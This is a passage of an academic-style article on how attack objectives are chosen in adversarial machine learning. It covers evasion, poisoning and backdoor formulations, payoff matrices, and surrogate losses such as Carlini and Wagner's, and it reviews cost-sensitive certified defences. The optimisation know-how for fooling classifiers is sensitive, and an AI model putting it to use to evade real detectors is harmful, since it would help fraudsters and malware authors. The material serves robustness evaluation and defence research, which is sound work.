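# Choosing the Attacker's Objective Function in Adversarial Machine Learning

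## What an attack objective contains

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. The field began with spam filters, intrusion detectors and malware scanners, which people have reasons to fool, and spread to image recognition and text classification from the mid-2010s. Researchers usually simulate attacks rather than wait for real ones. They write down a function of the system's predictions, called the *attack objective*, use an optimiser to search for the manipulation that maximises it, and then measure how badly the system performs. The *payoff* is what a real adversary gains from a given output on a given input, before costs. If the objective differs from the payoff, the attack that the optimiser finds may not be the best one for any real adversary.

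### Classifiers, losses and three kinds of attack

A *classifier* is a function that takes an input, such as an email, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate". Numbers called parameters determine its behaviour, and a training algorithm sets them using examples with known labels. A *loss function* scores how bad each mistake is, and the algorithm looks for the parameters that give the smallest total loss over the examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give squared error as a common choice of loss function. If the right answer is 1, an output of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 and an output of 0.2 has a loss of 0.64.

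Even the defender minimises a loss that only approximates the true cost of errors. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that this cost often has no precise and efficient representation. In a security filter, an error is either a false negative, which lets something harmful through, or a false positive, which blocks something harmless.

An *evasion attack* alters an input at the time of use, without changing the trained model, so that the model makes an error. For example, a spammer misspells the words that the filter associates with spam, or pads the message with words that mostly occur in ordinary mail.

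A *poisoning attack* adds or changes training data so that the trained model makes mistakes later. A hypothetical spammer in the 2010 paper wants to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, he sends harmless messages that say "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that only uses which words occur. If the filter retrains on the harmless version first, it learns to let the spam through.

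Poisoning is harder to compute than evasion, because the attacker has to reason through somebody else's training run. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field's first decade, write it as one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{D_p} \; L(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p, \theta)$$

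The right part describes the defender, who trains as usual on the clean data $D_{\text{tr}}$ mixed with the poison $D_p$ to get parameters $\theta^*$. The left part describes the attacker, who chooses the poison so that those parameters produce a high loss $L$ on a separate clean set $D_{\text{val}}$. Changing the poison changes the training run, so a straightforward search has to retrain the model repeatedly. The later survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) uses the same two-level form as a common framework for describing poisoning attacks.

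A *backdoor attack* is poisoning that makes the model err only on inputs carrying a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, a road-sign recogniser with a backdoor reads ordinary stop signs correctly but reads a stop sign with a particular mark as a speed limit. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. The attacker has to plant the association during training and show the trigger afterwards.

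### One template for all of them

All three attacks fit a single formula. Write $a$ for the attack, $x$ for an input with true label $y$, $x_a$ for the input as the model receives it, and $f_a$ for the model as the attack leaves it. The attacker solves

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\, w(x)\; u(f_a(x_a),\, y,\, x) \,\big] \;-\; \lambda\, D(a) \;-\; c(a)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the inputs the system will receive. In evasion, $f_a$ is the original model and the attacker chooses $x_a$. In poisoning, the attacker changes $f_a$ through the training data and leaves the inputs unaltered. In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes both $f_a$ and $x_a$.

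The weight $w(x)$ determines which inputs count. In spam or malware detection, it is zero for harmless inputs because, as Vorobeychik explains in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, the sender of a benign file wants it to stay benign and has no reason to disguise it. An attacker with a grudge against one person puts all the weight on that person's inputs, while one who wants to ruin the product spreads the weight evenly.

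The function $u$ specifies how much each output is worth to the attacker. The simplest version assigns 1 to any wrong label and 0 to the right one. Another assigns 1 to a single chosen wrong label and 0 to every other label. The value can also be an amount of money.

$w$ is technically redundant, since $u$ also depends on $x$ and could absorb it. Keeping them separate is still useful because a researcher can get one right and the other wrong.

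The term $D(a)$ is the rise in the model's error on inputs that the attacker wants left alone, and $\lambda$ is the weight the attacker gives to that rise. For a backdoor, those inputs are the ones without the trigger. If accuracy on them collapses, the owner will notice and retrain, so $\lambda$ is large. A subpopulation attack, which is poisoning meant to cause errors on only one defined group of inputs, also depends on this term. An attacker who wants every prediction to be wrong has no inputs to leave alone, so the objective doesn't need $D(a)$.

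The remaining parts are the cost $c(a)$ and the set $\mathcal{A}$ of attacks within the attacker's power. The cost makes some attacks less attractive, while the limits on $\mathcal{A}$ rule others out. Biggio and Roli collect examples of such limits. Malware must still work after it is disguised, so its author can add instructions that never execute but cannot remove the harmful ones. Against some detectors, this means the feature counts can only increase. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, and an attacker who can only put a sticker on an object cannot change the background. In what Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies training examples but does not control their labels.

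An attack's cost can also take the form of a lower payoff. Barreno and colleagues observe that a heavily obfuscated spam message may generate fewer sales, even when it reaches the inbox. If $u$ measures only delivery, the optimiser can make the advertisement unreadable without lowering $u$. To prevent this, $u$ can decrease as the message degrades, or $c(a)$ can include a penalty for obfuscation.

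The parts of this formula appear in earlier work. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues scored an attack by summing a cost $C(x, f(x), y)$, which combines $w$ and $u$, over the data on which the classifier runs. For ease of exposition, they assumed that every cost to the defender is a similar benefit to the attacker, and added that their arguments extend to other cost functions. Vorobeychik writes the poisoning objective as a utility of the trained parameters minus a cost of changing the data. Biggio and Roli give a general objective and state the limits on manipulation separately.

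Authors also differ over which quantity to maximise and which to hold fixed. Vorobeychik lists three options: get as close as possible to the goal within a budget, guarantee the goal with the least effort, or optimise a weighted sum of the two. Biggio and Roli argue that this choice misled much of the work on images. The 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues looked for the *smallest* change that flips a label because it set out to study what networks had learned, not to assess security. Many later papers did the same. But an attacker with room to change more has no reason to stop just past the decision boundary, and will use the whole budget to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Biggio and Roli point to work by Carlini and Wagner in which several defences designed against smallest-change attacks failed against high-confidence ones. I see no reason in their account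 to discard smallest-change attacks altogether, since these measure how sensitive a model is.

The average in the formula does not suit every attacker. Someone breaking into a network may need only one attempt to succeed, in which case the objective should use the probability of at least one success instead. If twenty variants of an intrusion each have an independent 5% chance of passing the detector, the average success rate is 5%, but the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

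### The older vocabulary

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes. The first is whether the attacker influences training (*causative*) or does not (*exploratory*). These correspond roughly to poisoning and evasion. The other two axes concern the attacker's goal and, according to their 2010 paper, determine the general shape of the cost function. Biggio and Roli later added another distinction, the specificity of the error.

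| Older term | Meaning | Place in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Harmful inputs get through | $u$ pays for false negatives |
| Availability | The system stops serving its legitimate users | $u$ pays for false positives, or for errors of any sort |
| Targeted | The attacker cares about one input or a few | $w$ sits on those inputs |
| Indiscriminate | The attacker cares about a broad class of inputs | $w$ spreads widely |
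| Error-specific | Only one chosen wrong label will do | $u$ pays for that label |
| Error-generic | Any wrong label will do | $u$ pays for every wrong label |

Availability has two entries because its definition changed. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues used the term for attacks that cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable. By 2010 they meant denial of service, usually through false positives, as when an unscrupulous merchant gets a security filter to block a competitor's customers. For an optimiser attacking a spam filter, letting spam in counts toward the objective under the first definition, as does blocking real mail, but it doesn't count under the second.

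The definition of integrity also changed. For Biggio and Roli, an integrity violation evades detection *without* compromising normal operation, so it involves the penalty $D(a)$ as well as the payoff. Like Vassilev and colleagues, they also list privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data. These attacks do not fit the template, because the attacker gains knowledge and the model need not make any mistake.

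### Two meanings of "targeted"

In the table, "targeted" describes the choice of input, but much of the literature on images uses it for the choice of output. Vorobeychik, for example, defines a targeted attack as one that pushes the prediction towards a label the attacker picked, and an untargeted attack as one that maximises the error with respect to the true label. Biggio and Roli note the conflict in a footnote and do not adopt the image literature's usage.

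"Targeted" probably has two meanings for historical reasons. Barreno and colleagues considered only two classes, where the only wrong answer to "spam" is "legitimate", so the attacker has no choice of wrong label. With a thousand classes the choice matters, and researchers reused the word "targeted" for attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. Poisoning papers can use both senses at once. For example, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) defines a targeted attack as one that gets a particular test example misclassified as a particular class.

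From here on, *class-targeted* means the attacker wants one chosen wrong output, and *class-untargeted* means any wrong output will do. An *instance-targeted* attack is poisoning meant to change the output on one or a few known inputs. An *indiscriminate* attack is poisoning meant to lower accuracy over the whole input distribution. Lu and colleagues use this term, while others call it an availability attack.

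Whether an attack targets a particular input is independent of whether the attacker wants a particular wrong class. Suppose an attacker poisons the training data of a road-sign recogniser. If the attacker wants the recogniser to read the stop sign at one junction as a speed limit, the attack is instance-targeted and class-targeted. If any misreading of that sign would do, the attack is instance-targeted and class-untargeted. If the attacker wants to lower accuracy on all signs, however they are misread, the attack is indiscriminate and class-untargeted. If the attacker wants the recogniser to read as many signs as possible as speed limits, the attack is indiscriminate and class-targeted.

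### A hundred payments

An invented example shows how much $w$ and $u$ matter. A fraudster has 100 fraudulent payments to get past a bank's classifier. Ninety are worth \$20 each and ten are worth \$2,000 each. The fraudster receives the full amount of each approved payment and nothing for a blocked one. The fraudster can run one of two evasion attacks, which cost the same.

| | Attack P | Attack Q |
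|---|---|---|
| \$20 payments approved, out of 90 | 60 | 0 |
| \$2,000 payments approved, out of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Success rate | 60% | 8% |
| Payoff | \$1,200 | \$16,000 |
| Average payoff per payment attempted | \$12 | \$160 |

The success rate is the template with $w = 1$ for every payment and $u = 1$ for every approval. It ranks P first by a wide margin. If $u$ is instead the amount of the approved payment, Q ranks first, with more than thirteen times as much money as P. The model, the payments and the two attacks are the same in both calculations.

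Improving P would not fix the problem. An attack that got all ninety small payments approved would score 90% but bring in only \$1,800, which is less than one large payment. An optimiser working on the success rate would still concentrate on the small payments, because there are nine times as many of them and each counts as much as a large one. A bank that tested its classifier with this objective would therefore learn mainly about \$20 fraud.

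Vorobeychik concedes that maximising error is "in any case a proxy" but defends it as an effective way to make progress. This defence is reasonable when errors are worth about the same. If all hundred payments were worth \$20, the payoff would be \$20 times the number approved, so success rate and payoff would rank attacks in the same order. In the case above, with the small payments still at \$20, P and Q would have equal payoffs if each large payment were worth \$150. If the large payments were worth more than that, the attack with the higher success rate would have the lower payoff.

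## Payoffs over outputs: any error, a chosen error, or a price for each error

In the fraud example, the payoff function $u$ assigned values to only two outputs, approved and blocked. A classifier with more labels gives the attacker more outcomes to compare. In the formulas below, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of altered inputs $x_a$ that an evasion attacker can reach from $x$.

### Three forms of the payoff

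In a class-untargeted attack, any wrong label will do:

$$\max_{x_a \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \; \mathbf{1}[f(x_a) \neq y]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In a class-targeted attack, the attacker first chooses a wrong label $t$:

$$\max_{x_a \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \; \mathbf{1}[f(x_a) = t]$$

The general case puts a price on every error:

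$$\max_{x_a \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \; V_{y,\,f(x_a)}$$

$V$ is the *payoff matrix*. It has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class, and the entry $V_{yk}$ is what the attacker gains when the model labels an input of class $y$ as $k$. The diagonal is normally zero because the attacker gains nothing from a correct prediction. With ten classes, that leaves 90 entries. The class-untargeted goal sets all 90 to 1. The class-targeted goal sets the nine in column $t$ to 1 and the rest to 0.

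A payoff matrix assigns the same payoffs to every input in a class, so it treats a \$20 fraud the same as a \$2,000 one. The later discussion of profit-seeking attackers covers payoffs that vary between inputs.

Vorobeychik fits the first two goals into one problem by replacing the indicator with a loss between the prediction and a label $y_T$. The class-targeted attacker minimises this loss with $y_T = t$, and the class-untargeted attacker maximises it with $y_T = y$. The untargeted attacker has no target label, so the class the input ends up in depends on the model.

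### Why "any error" usually means the nearest one

Let $d_k(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to $x$ that makes the model assign it label $k$. If every wrong label is worth the same, an attacker who wants to change as little as possible picks the wrong label with the smallest $d_k(x)$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes class-untargeted attacks as a faster, often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on each wrong label and keeping the closest result. The nearest wrong label for a husky is likely to be another sled dog, such as a malamute, because only fine details distinguish the two, while almost everything in the picture distinguishes a husky from an airplane.

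Untargeted attacks that use their whole perturbation budget also tend to push the input into the class the model ranks second. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. A common untargeted attack increases $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and the derivative of this loss with respect to the score of a wrong class $k$ is $p_k$. Suppose the model correctly labels a photograph as a malamute with 90% probability, and gives husky 9% and airplane 0.01%. The attack's first step then puts 900 times as much weight on raising the husky score as on raising the airplane score. The result also depends on how easily changes to the pixels can move each score, but husky starts with a large advantage.

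Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, noticed this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They complained of "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog for another. Their remedy was to target the label that the model considers least likely for the image:

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_{k} \; p(k \mid x)$$

For a well-trained classifier this label is usually very unlike the true one, so the attack turns a dog into an airplane.

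In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) later counted which wrong labels models give to attacked images. They took 19,025 images that seven models all classified correctly, attacked them on one model, and kept the 289,244 altered images that fooled another. About 71% of these received a label that had already been in the top five for the unaltered image. About 85% of the altered dog pictures were labeled as another kind of dog. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so a wrong label drawn at random would be another canine 13% of the time. For cats, which have 13 classes, the observed rate was 51% and the random rate would be about 1%.

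In that study, Ozbulak and colleagues targeted their attacks at a class on the first model and counted any wrong answer from the second as a success. Their figures therefore describe the errors that carry over between models, which may differ slightly from the errors an untargeted optimiser produces on the model it attacks.

Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) tested the second case in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They ran an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes fall into animals and vehicles, and on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes fall into twenty groups. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 80% of the errors stayed inside the right group, compared with 50% for a group picked at random. On CIFAR-100, 37% did, compared with 5%. Errors favoured similar classes on both datasets, but most errors on CIFAR-100 still crossed into another group. The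 tendency for the nearest class to be a near-synonym therefore depends on how the dataset divides images into classes.

The model's ordinary mistakes on unaltered images stayed inside the group about as often as those caused by the untargeted attack, at 84% and 34%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the untargeted attack is no better than no attack at causing errors between groups. That conclusion is too strong, because the percentages are shares of the errors and the attack causes far more errors. If an attack raised the error rate from 5% to 95% and a fifth of the errors were between groups in both cases, errors between groups would rise from 1% of images to 19%.

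Their own attack tries every label outside the true label's group until one works. In the payoff matrix, this sets $V_{yk}$ to 0 for labels in the same group and 1 for all others. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) also groups labels by meaning and rules out errors within a group. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) grades errors more finely, by the distance between two labels in a tree of categories.

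Changing a classifier's coarse label takes a more perceptible change to the input than changing its fine label. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) measures this difference for projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes many small steps. Its perceptibility score was 0.0262 for attacks on the coarse label, more than three times the 0.0078 for attacks on the fine label. An attacker who gains nothing from swapping one dog label for another needs the larger change, but the class-untargeted objective does not reward it.

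### Detection tasks pay in one direction

In spam, malware and fraud detection there are two classes, and the payoff matrix for someone trying to get past the detector has a single non-zero entry:

| | Predicted harmless | Predicted harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly harmless** | 0 | 0 |
| **Truly harmful** | $V$ | 0 |

For a harmful input, the class-untargeted goal matches this payoff. It no longer matches when a researcher runs the untargeted attack on the whole test set, because the success rate then also counts benign files that were flipped. If the set has 500 malicious and 500 benign files, and an attack flips 50 of the malicious ones and 450 of the benign ones, its success rate is 50%, but it gets only 10% of the malware through. The merchant who wants a filter to block a competitor's mail has the opposite matrix, with the non-zero entry in the top right.

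With more than two classes, the nearest wrong label may again be useless to the attacker. Suppose a scanner sorts files into "benign" and fifty families of malware, and quarantines anything that is not benign. The smallest change that alters a trojan's label may only move it into a neighbouring family. An untargeted test would count that as a success, even though the scanner still quarantines the file. The attacker gains only if the file is labelled "benign", so the attack should be class-targeted even though the attacker has no interest in labels as such.

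### Easy, average and hard targets

If a researcher wants a targeted attack and has no particular adversary in mind, some rule has to supply the target. Carlini and Wagner use three:

- In the *best case*, they attack every wrong class and report the one that took the least change.
- In the *average case*, they draw the target uniformly at random from the wrong labels.
- In the *worst case*, they attack every wrong class and report the one that took the most change.

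Carlini and Wagner use "best" and "worst" from the attacker's point of view. Ma and colleagues use "worst-case" for an attack that succeeds if it can reach any label outside the group. That is the worst case for the defender, so it is closer to Carlini and Wagner's best case.

The average sizes of the changes show how much the rule matters. The figures below are $L_2$ distances, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time in all nine cells.

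| Dataset | Classes | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

Reaching the hardest target label takes about twice as much change to the image as reaching the easiest on MNIST, three times as much on CIFAR-10 and seven times as much on ImageNet. To save time on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 random target labels per image, so the full gap is probably wider. When they counted altered pixels instead, the ImageNet average was 48 for the easiest label and 5,200 for the hardest.

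The best case measures the smallest change that causes some error, which is the right measure for an attacker who profits equally from all errors. The average case measures the typical difficulty for an attacker whose target label is unrelated to which classes the model treats as similar. The worst case shows whether the attacker can reach every label.

The two extremes are also useful when an attacker's payoffs are unknown. If the attacker can reach even the hardest label within budget, it can also reach the label with the highest payoff. If even the easiest label is out of reach, no payoff matrix makes the attack worthwhile, although a failed attack is weak evidence of this because a better optimiser might succeed. For budgets between the two extremes, which is a wide range on ImageNet, whether the attack is worthwhile depends on $V$.

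The choice of target can also change which attack looks good. Carlini and Wagner tested the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and an iterative version that takes many smaller ones. With any error allowed on ImageNet, both succeeded on every image with the same average change. With a random target, the one-step method succeeded 2% of the time and the iterative one 99%. With the hardest target the figures were 0% and 98%. (They also compared seven loss functions for the optimiser, which is a separate choice from the target and belongs to the next section.)

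Researchers have since looked for ways to find easy and hard targets with less computation. Kurakin and colleagues' least likely label takes a single prediction and no trial attacks. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) uses pretrained models to choose targets by how similar the class names are in meaning. In tests on three vision architectures and five attacks, CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, found distant, hard-to-reach labels better than a baseline built on the WordNet dictionary. The two did about equally well for easy labels. Choosing targets this way makes evaluations more repeatable, but a label that is hard to reach or far away in meaning can still be of no use to an attacker.

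### The banned item

An online marketplace might use a classifier to sort listings into "banned", "restricted" and "allowed". A seller with a banned item gains 1 if the classifier labels it "restricted", because a few buyers can see it, and 10 if the label is "allowed". Getting "restricted" takes 1 unit of change to the listing and getting "allowed" takes 3. Each unit reduces the seller's gain by 2, for instance because a vaguer description loses some buyers.

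| New label | Payoff | Change needed | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 1 | 1 unit | 2 | −1 |
| Allowed | 10 | 3 units | 6 | 4 |
| Banned (no attack) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest-change attack stops at "restricted" because that is the nearest wrong label. The seller loses 1 and would have done better to leave the listing alone. An attack that maximises payoff minus cost continues to "allowed" and nets the seller 4.

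The result does not depend much on the price of a unit. If a unit costs $c$, "restricted" nets $1 - c$ and "allowed" nets $10 - 3c$. "Allowed" is better whenever $c$ is below 4.5, and it is profitable below about 3.33. Above 3.33, both lose money and the seller should do nothing. So "restricted" is the best choice only if a unit costs less than 1 and something other than price stops the seller from making 3 units of change.

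Carlini and Wagner's rules would not reliably find the right target either. With these two wrong labels, the worst case happens to be the right target, "allowed". But if there were a third wrong label, "recalled", that also blocked the sale, paid 0 and took 6 units, the worst-case attack would target it and lose 12. A random target would lose 3 on average. The seller can find the right label by running a targeted attack on each label that pays something and comparing the net gains. This is the best-case search with a different rule for picking the winner, and it is faster if most entries in the matrix are zero.

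Suppose the marketplace's engineers retrain the classifier so that "restricted" takes a change of 5 units instead of 1. The seller still nets 4, although the classifier looks much more robust because the smallest change that causes an error has risen from 1 unit to 3. If the engineers had instead raised the change needed for "allowed" from 3 units to 5, the smallest change that causes an error would still be 1 unit, but the seller's best attack would only break even.

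### Defences that use a cost matrix

Training a network against the errors that matter dates mainly from Zhang and Evans's *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018). Earlier work on adversaries with unequal costs dealt with simple classifiers such as naive Bayes. Zhang and Evans give each pair of classes a cost $C_{jk}$, the harm to the model's owner when an attacker alters an input of class $j$ so that the model labels it $k$. In the simplest version, each cost is 0 if the error doesn't matter and 1 if it does.

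Their method builds on a technique by Wong and Kolter for *certifying* a model, which means proving that no change up to a size $\epsilon$ can cause an error. For an input $x$ of class $j$, the technique computes a number $J_{jk}(x)$ that is guaranteed to be no larger than the true class's lead over class $k$ after any permitted change. If $J_{jk}(x)$ is positive, no such change can produce label $k$. The network trains on its ordinary loss plus a penalty for each input:

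$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{k} C_{jk}\, e^{-J_{jk}(x)}\Big)$$

Pairs with zero cost drop out of the sum, so training does not specifically protect them. For a pair with a guaranteed lead of 2, a cost of 1 gives a penalty of 0.13 and a cost of 10 gives 0.86. A separate weight sets the balance between this penalty and ordinary accuracy.

On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.2, Zhang and Evans compared their networks with a baseline trained using Wong and Kolter's method to resist all errors equally. The baseline had no guarantee against a 4 being classified as a 9 for 10.08% of the test images of 4s. Training against only that error reduced the figure to 1.02%. Training against every error that turned another digit into a 1 reduced the number of vulnerable images from 198 to 12. Gains were smaller when the matrix penalized more errors. Protecting the odd digits against every error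 reduced the rate only from 14.45% to 9.97%. Ordinary accuracy stayed about the same in all these tests.

Zhang and Evans also tried graded costs, loosely based on cheque forgery. Only changes to a larger digit counted, and the cost was the square of the difference, so turning a 1 into a 9 cost 64 and turning an 8 into a 9 cost 1. The average certified cost per image fell from 2.245 to 0.947. A forger's actual gain would be proportional to the difference itself, multiplied by 10 or 100 depending on the digit's position, so the squared costs are more a test of the method than a realistic model of forgery. Zhang and Evans say that these datasets have no obvious cost matrix and that the technique worked only on small networks.

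Their measure of cost could also mislead because it differs from an attacker's payoff. For each image, it adds up the costs of *all* the labels that the certificate cannot rule out. But the model outputs one label at a time, so an attacker collects at most the largest of these costs. An image with nine reachable labels costing 1 each scores 9, the same as an image with one reachable label costing 9, even though the first is worth 1 to the attacker and the second is worth 9.

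Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, keep the sum but extend the approach to larger networks. In randomized smoothing, the system classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and takes a vote. If the correct label wins with probability $p_A$ and its strongest rival has probability $p_B$, no change with an $L_2$ size below

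$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

can alter the result, where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Xin and colleagues take $p_B$ only from the labels that carry a cost. Suppose the noisy copies of a banned listing come out as "banned" 80% of the time, "restricted" 15%, "recalled" 3% and "allowed" 2%, with $\sigma = 0.5$. The ordinary radius is 0.47. If the marketplace only minds "allowed", the radius is 0.72. The classifier is the same in both cases.

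They then train the network to enlarge these radii. On CIFAR-10, with one class to protect, the best standard method certified 27.3% of that class and theirs certified 54.8%. An existing method with extra weight on the protected class reached 53.5%, so nearly all of this gain came from using costs at all, rather than from their particular method. On a single protected pair, their method had similar certified robustness to Zhang and Evans's (93.5% against 92.4%) but much higher overall accuracy (80.9% against 61.2%). With costs of 1, 1 and 10 on three errors, its certified cost was 2.39 against 2.78. The two methods' guarantees differ in kind, because a certificate from randomized smoothing relies on sampling and holds only with high probability.

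*Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) periodically attacks the model during training, records which classes the errors go to, and adds a penalty for the most systematic confusions. The defender therefore doesn't have to write down a matrix of how bad each error is. But frequent errors are often the ones that are easy to cause, so on the marketplace's classifier the method would probably focus on errors involving "restricted".

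Whoever writes the matrix must decide whose costs it represents. Xin and colleagues also tested their method on photographs of skin lesions, with a cost of 10 for calling a malignant lesion benign and 1 for the reverse. Their network certified 34.4% of the cost-sensitive images, against 21.7% for the best alternative, though it found only 41.3% of the malignant lesions even without an attack. The 10:1 ratio sensibly reflects the harm to patients, but it is less clear who would attack the system to have a cancer missed. A clinic that bills for unnecessary surgery would want benign lesions labelled malignant, the error with the lower cost in the matrix.

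## Surrogate losses: what the optimiser is told to maximise

Once the attacker knows which errors are useful, an optimiser has to find an input that produces one. How useful an input is depends on the predicted label, which changes in jumps. Suppose a model's score for "malamute" is 3.00 points above its score for "husky". If a small change to one pixel cuts the lead to 2.99, the label is still "malamute" and the number of errors is still zero. The derivative of the error count is therefore zero for every pixel, except exactly on the decision boundary, where it doesn't exist. An optimiser that follows derivatives gets no information from it.

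A *surrogate loss* is a smooth function that the optimiser maximises in place of the true objective. In the example, the lead with its sign reversed would do, since it rose by 0.01. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then repeats one step many times:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the surrogate loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted input if the step went too far. This version uses only the sign of each derivative and is for attackers who may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount.

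The surrogate guides the search, but researchers score the result by counting errors. They usually report *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly after the attack. An attack with a poor surrogate misses errors that exist, so the model looks more robust than it is.

### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner compared seven surrogates for a class-targeted attack. Their optimiser minimises $D(x, x') + c \cdot f(x')$, where $D$ is the size of the change, $c$ is a constant, and $f$ is a function that is zero or negative exactly when the model assigns the target label $t$. Write $Z_i$ for the model's score for class $i$, called a *logit*, and $F_i$ for the probability the model computes from the logits. Three of the candidates show most of what matters:

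$$f_2 = \big(\max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t\big)^+ \qquad f_4 = (0.5 - F_t)^+ \qquad f_6 = \big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t\big)^+$$

The symbol $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values with zero. $f_1$ is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and $f_5$ also uses the logarithm of $F_t$. $f_3$ and $f_7$ are smoothed versions of $f_2$ and $f_6$. The published formulas for $f_1$ and $f_5$ seem to contain misprints. The one for $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

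The results below are for 1,000 MNIST digits and one of the three methods Carlini and Wagner tried for keeping pixels in the valid range. Distortion is the average $L_2$ distance over successful attacks only.

| Surrogate | Success, random target | Distortion | Success, hardest target | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ (cross-entropy) | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| $f_2$ (margin between probabilities) | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
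| $f_3$ (smoothed $f_2$) | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| $f_4$ (probability below 0.5) | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| $f_5$ (logarithm of probability) | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
| $f_6$ (margin between logits) | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| $f_7$ (smoothed $f_6$) | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The low distortions for $f_2$ to $f_4$ are misleading, because these surrogates probably succeeded mainly on the easier images.

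$f_2$ applies to probabilities the same formula that $f_6$ applies to logits, yet attacks succeeded 44% of the time with $f_2$ and every time with $f_6$. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a logit of 20 and the target a logit of 0. Raising the target's logit to 1 reduces the margin between logits by 1, but it reduces the margin between probabilities by only about 0.000000007, because the target's probability is still almost zero. The value of $f_2$ therefore barely changes, which gives the optimiser very little guidance.

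Carlini and Wagner's table does not support their claim that cross-entropy performed worst of the seven. Cross-entropy succeeded on every image, while $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ failed on some. However, it needed about 25% more distortion than $f_6$ for a random target and 29% more for the hardest target, so an attacker with a tight limit on distortion would still fail on some images.

They explain the failures through the constant $c$. Under $f_4$, the gradient near the original image is tiny, so $c$ has to be huge for the optimiser to move at all. The gradient grows exponentially as the input approaches the boundary. With the same $c$, the loss term then outweighs the distance term, and the optimiser makes larger changes than necessary. When they allowed constants from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the average for $f_4$ was $10^6$. The target's logit, by contrast, rises roughly linearly between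 the original image and the adversarial one, so a single value of $c$ suits $f_6$ throughout.

Carlini and Wagner say that the argument for cross-entropy is similar, but this is doubtful for a targeted attack. The derivative of $-\log F_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $F_t - 1$, which is close to −1 when the target is very unlikely, so the gradient doesn't vanish at the start. It does vanish at the start of a class-untargeted attack if the model is confident and correct. In that attack the optimiser maximises $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label, and the derivative with respect to the correct logit is $p_y - 1$, which is then almost zero.

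Their final attack used $f_6$, modified so that the loss keeps falling past zero until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by a chosen amount $\kappa$. This lets an attacker aim for a confident error. The attack succeeded on every image against *defensive distillation*, a training method that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

### The scale-invariant loss in AutoAttack

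Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify cross-entropy as one of two reasons why PGD can overestimate robustness. (The other is its fixed step size.) Writing $z_i$ for the logits, the gradient of the untargeted cross-entropy is

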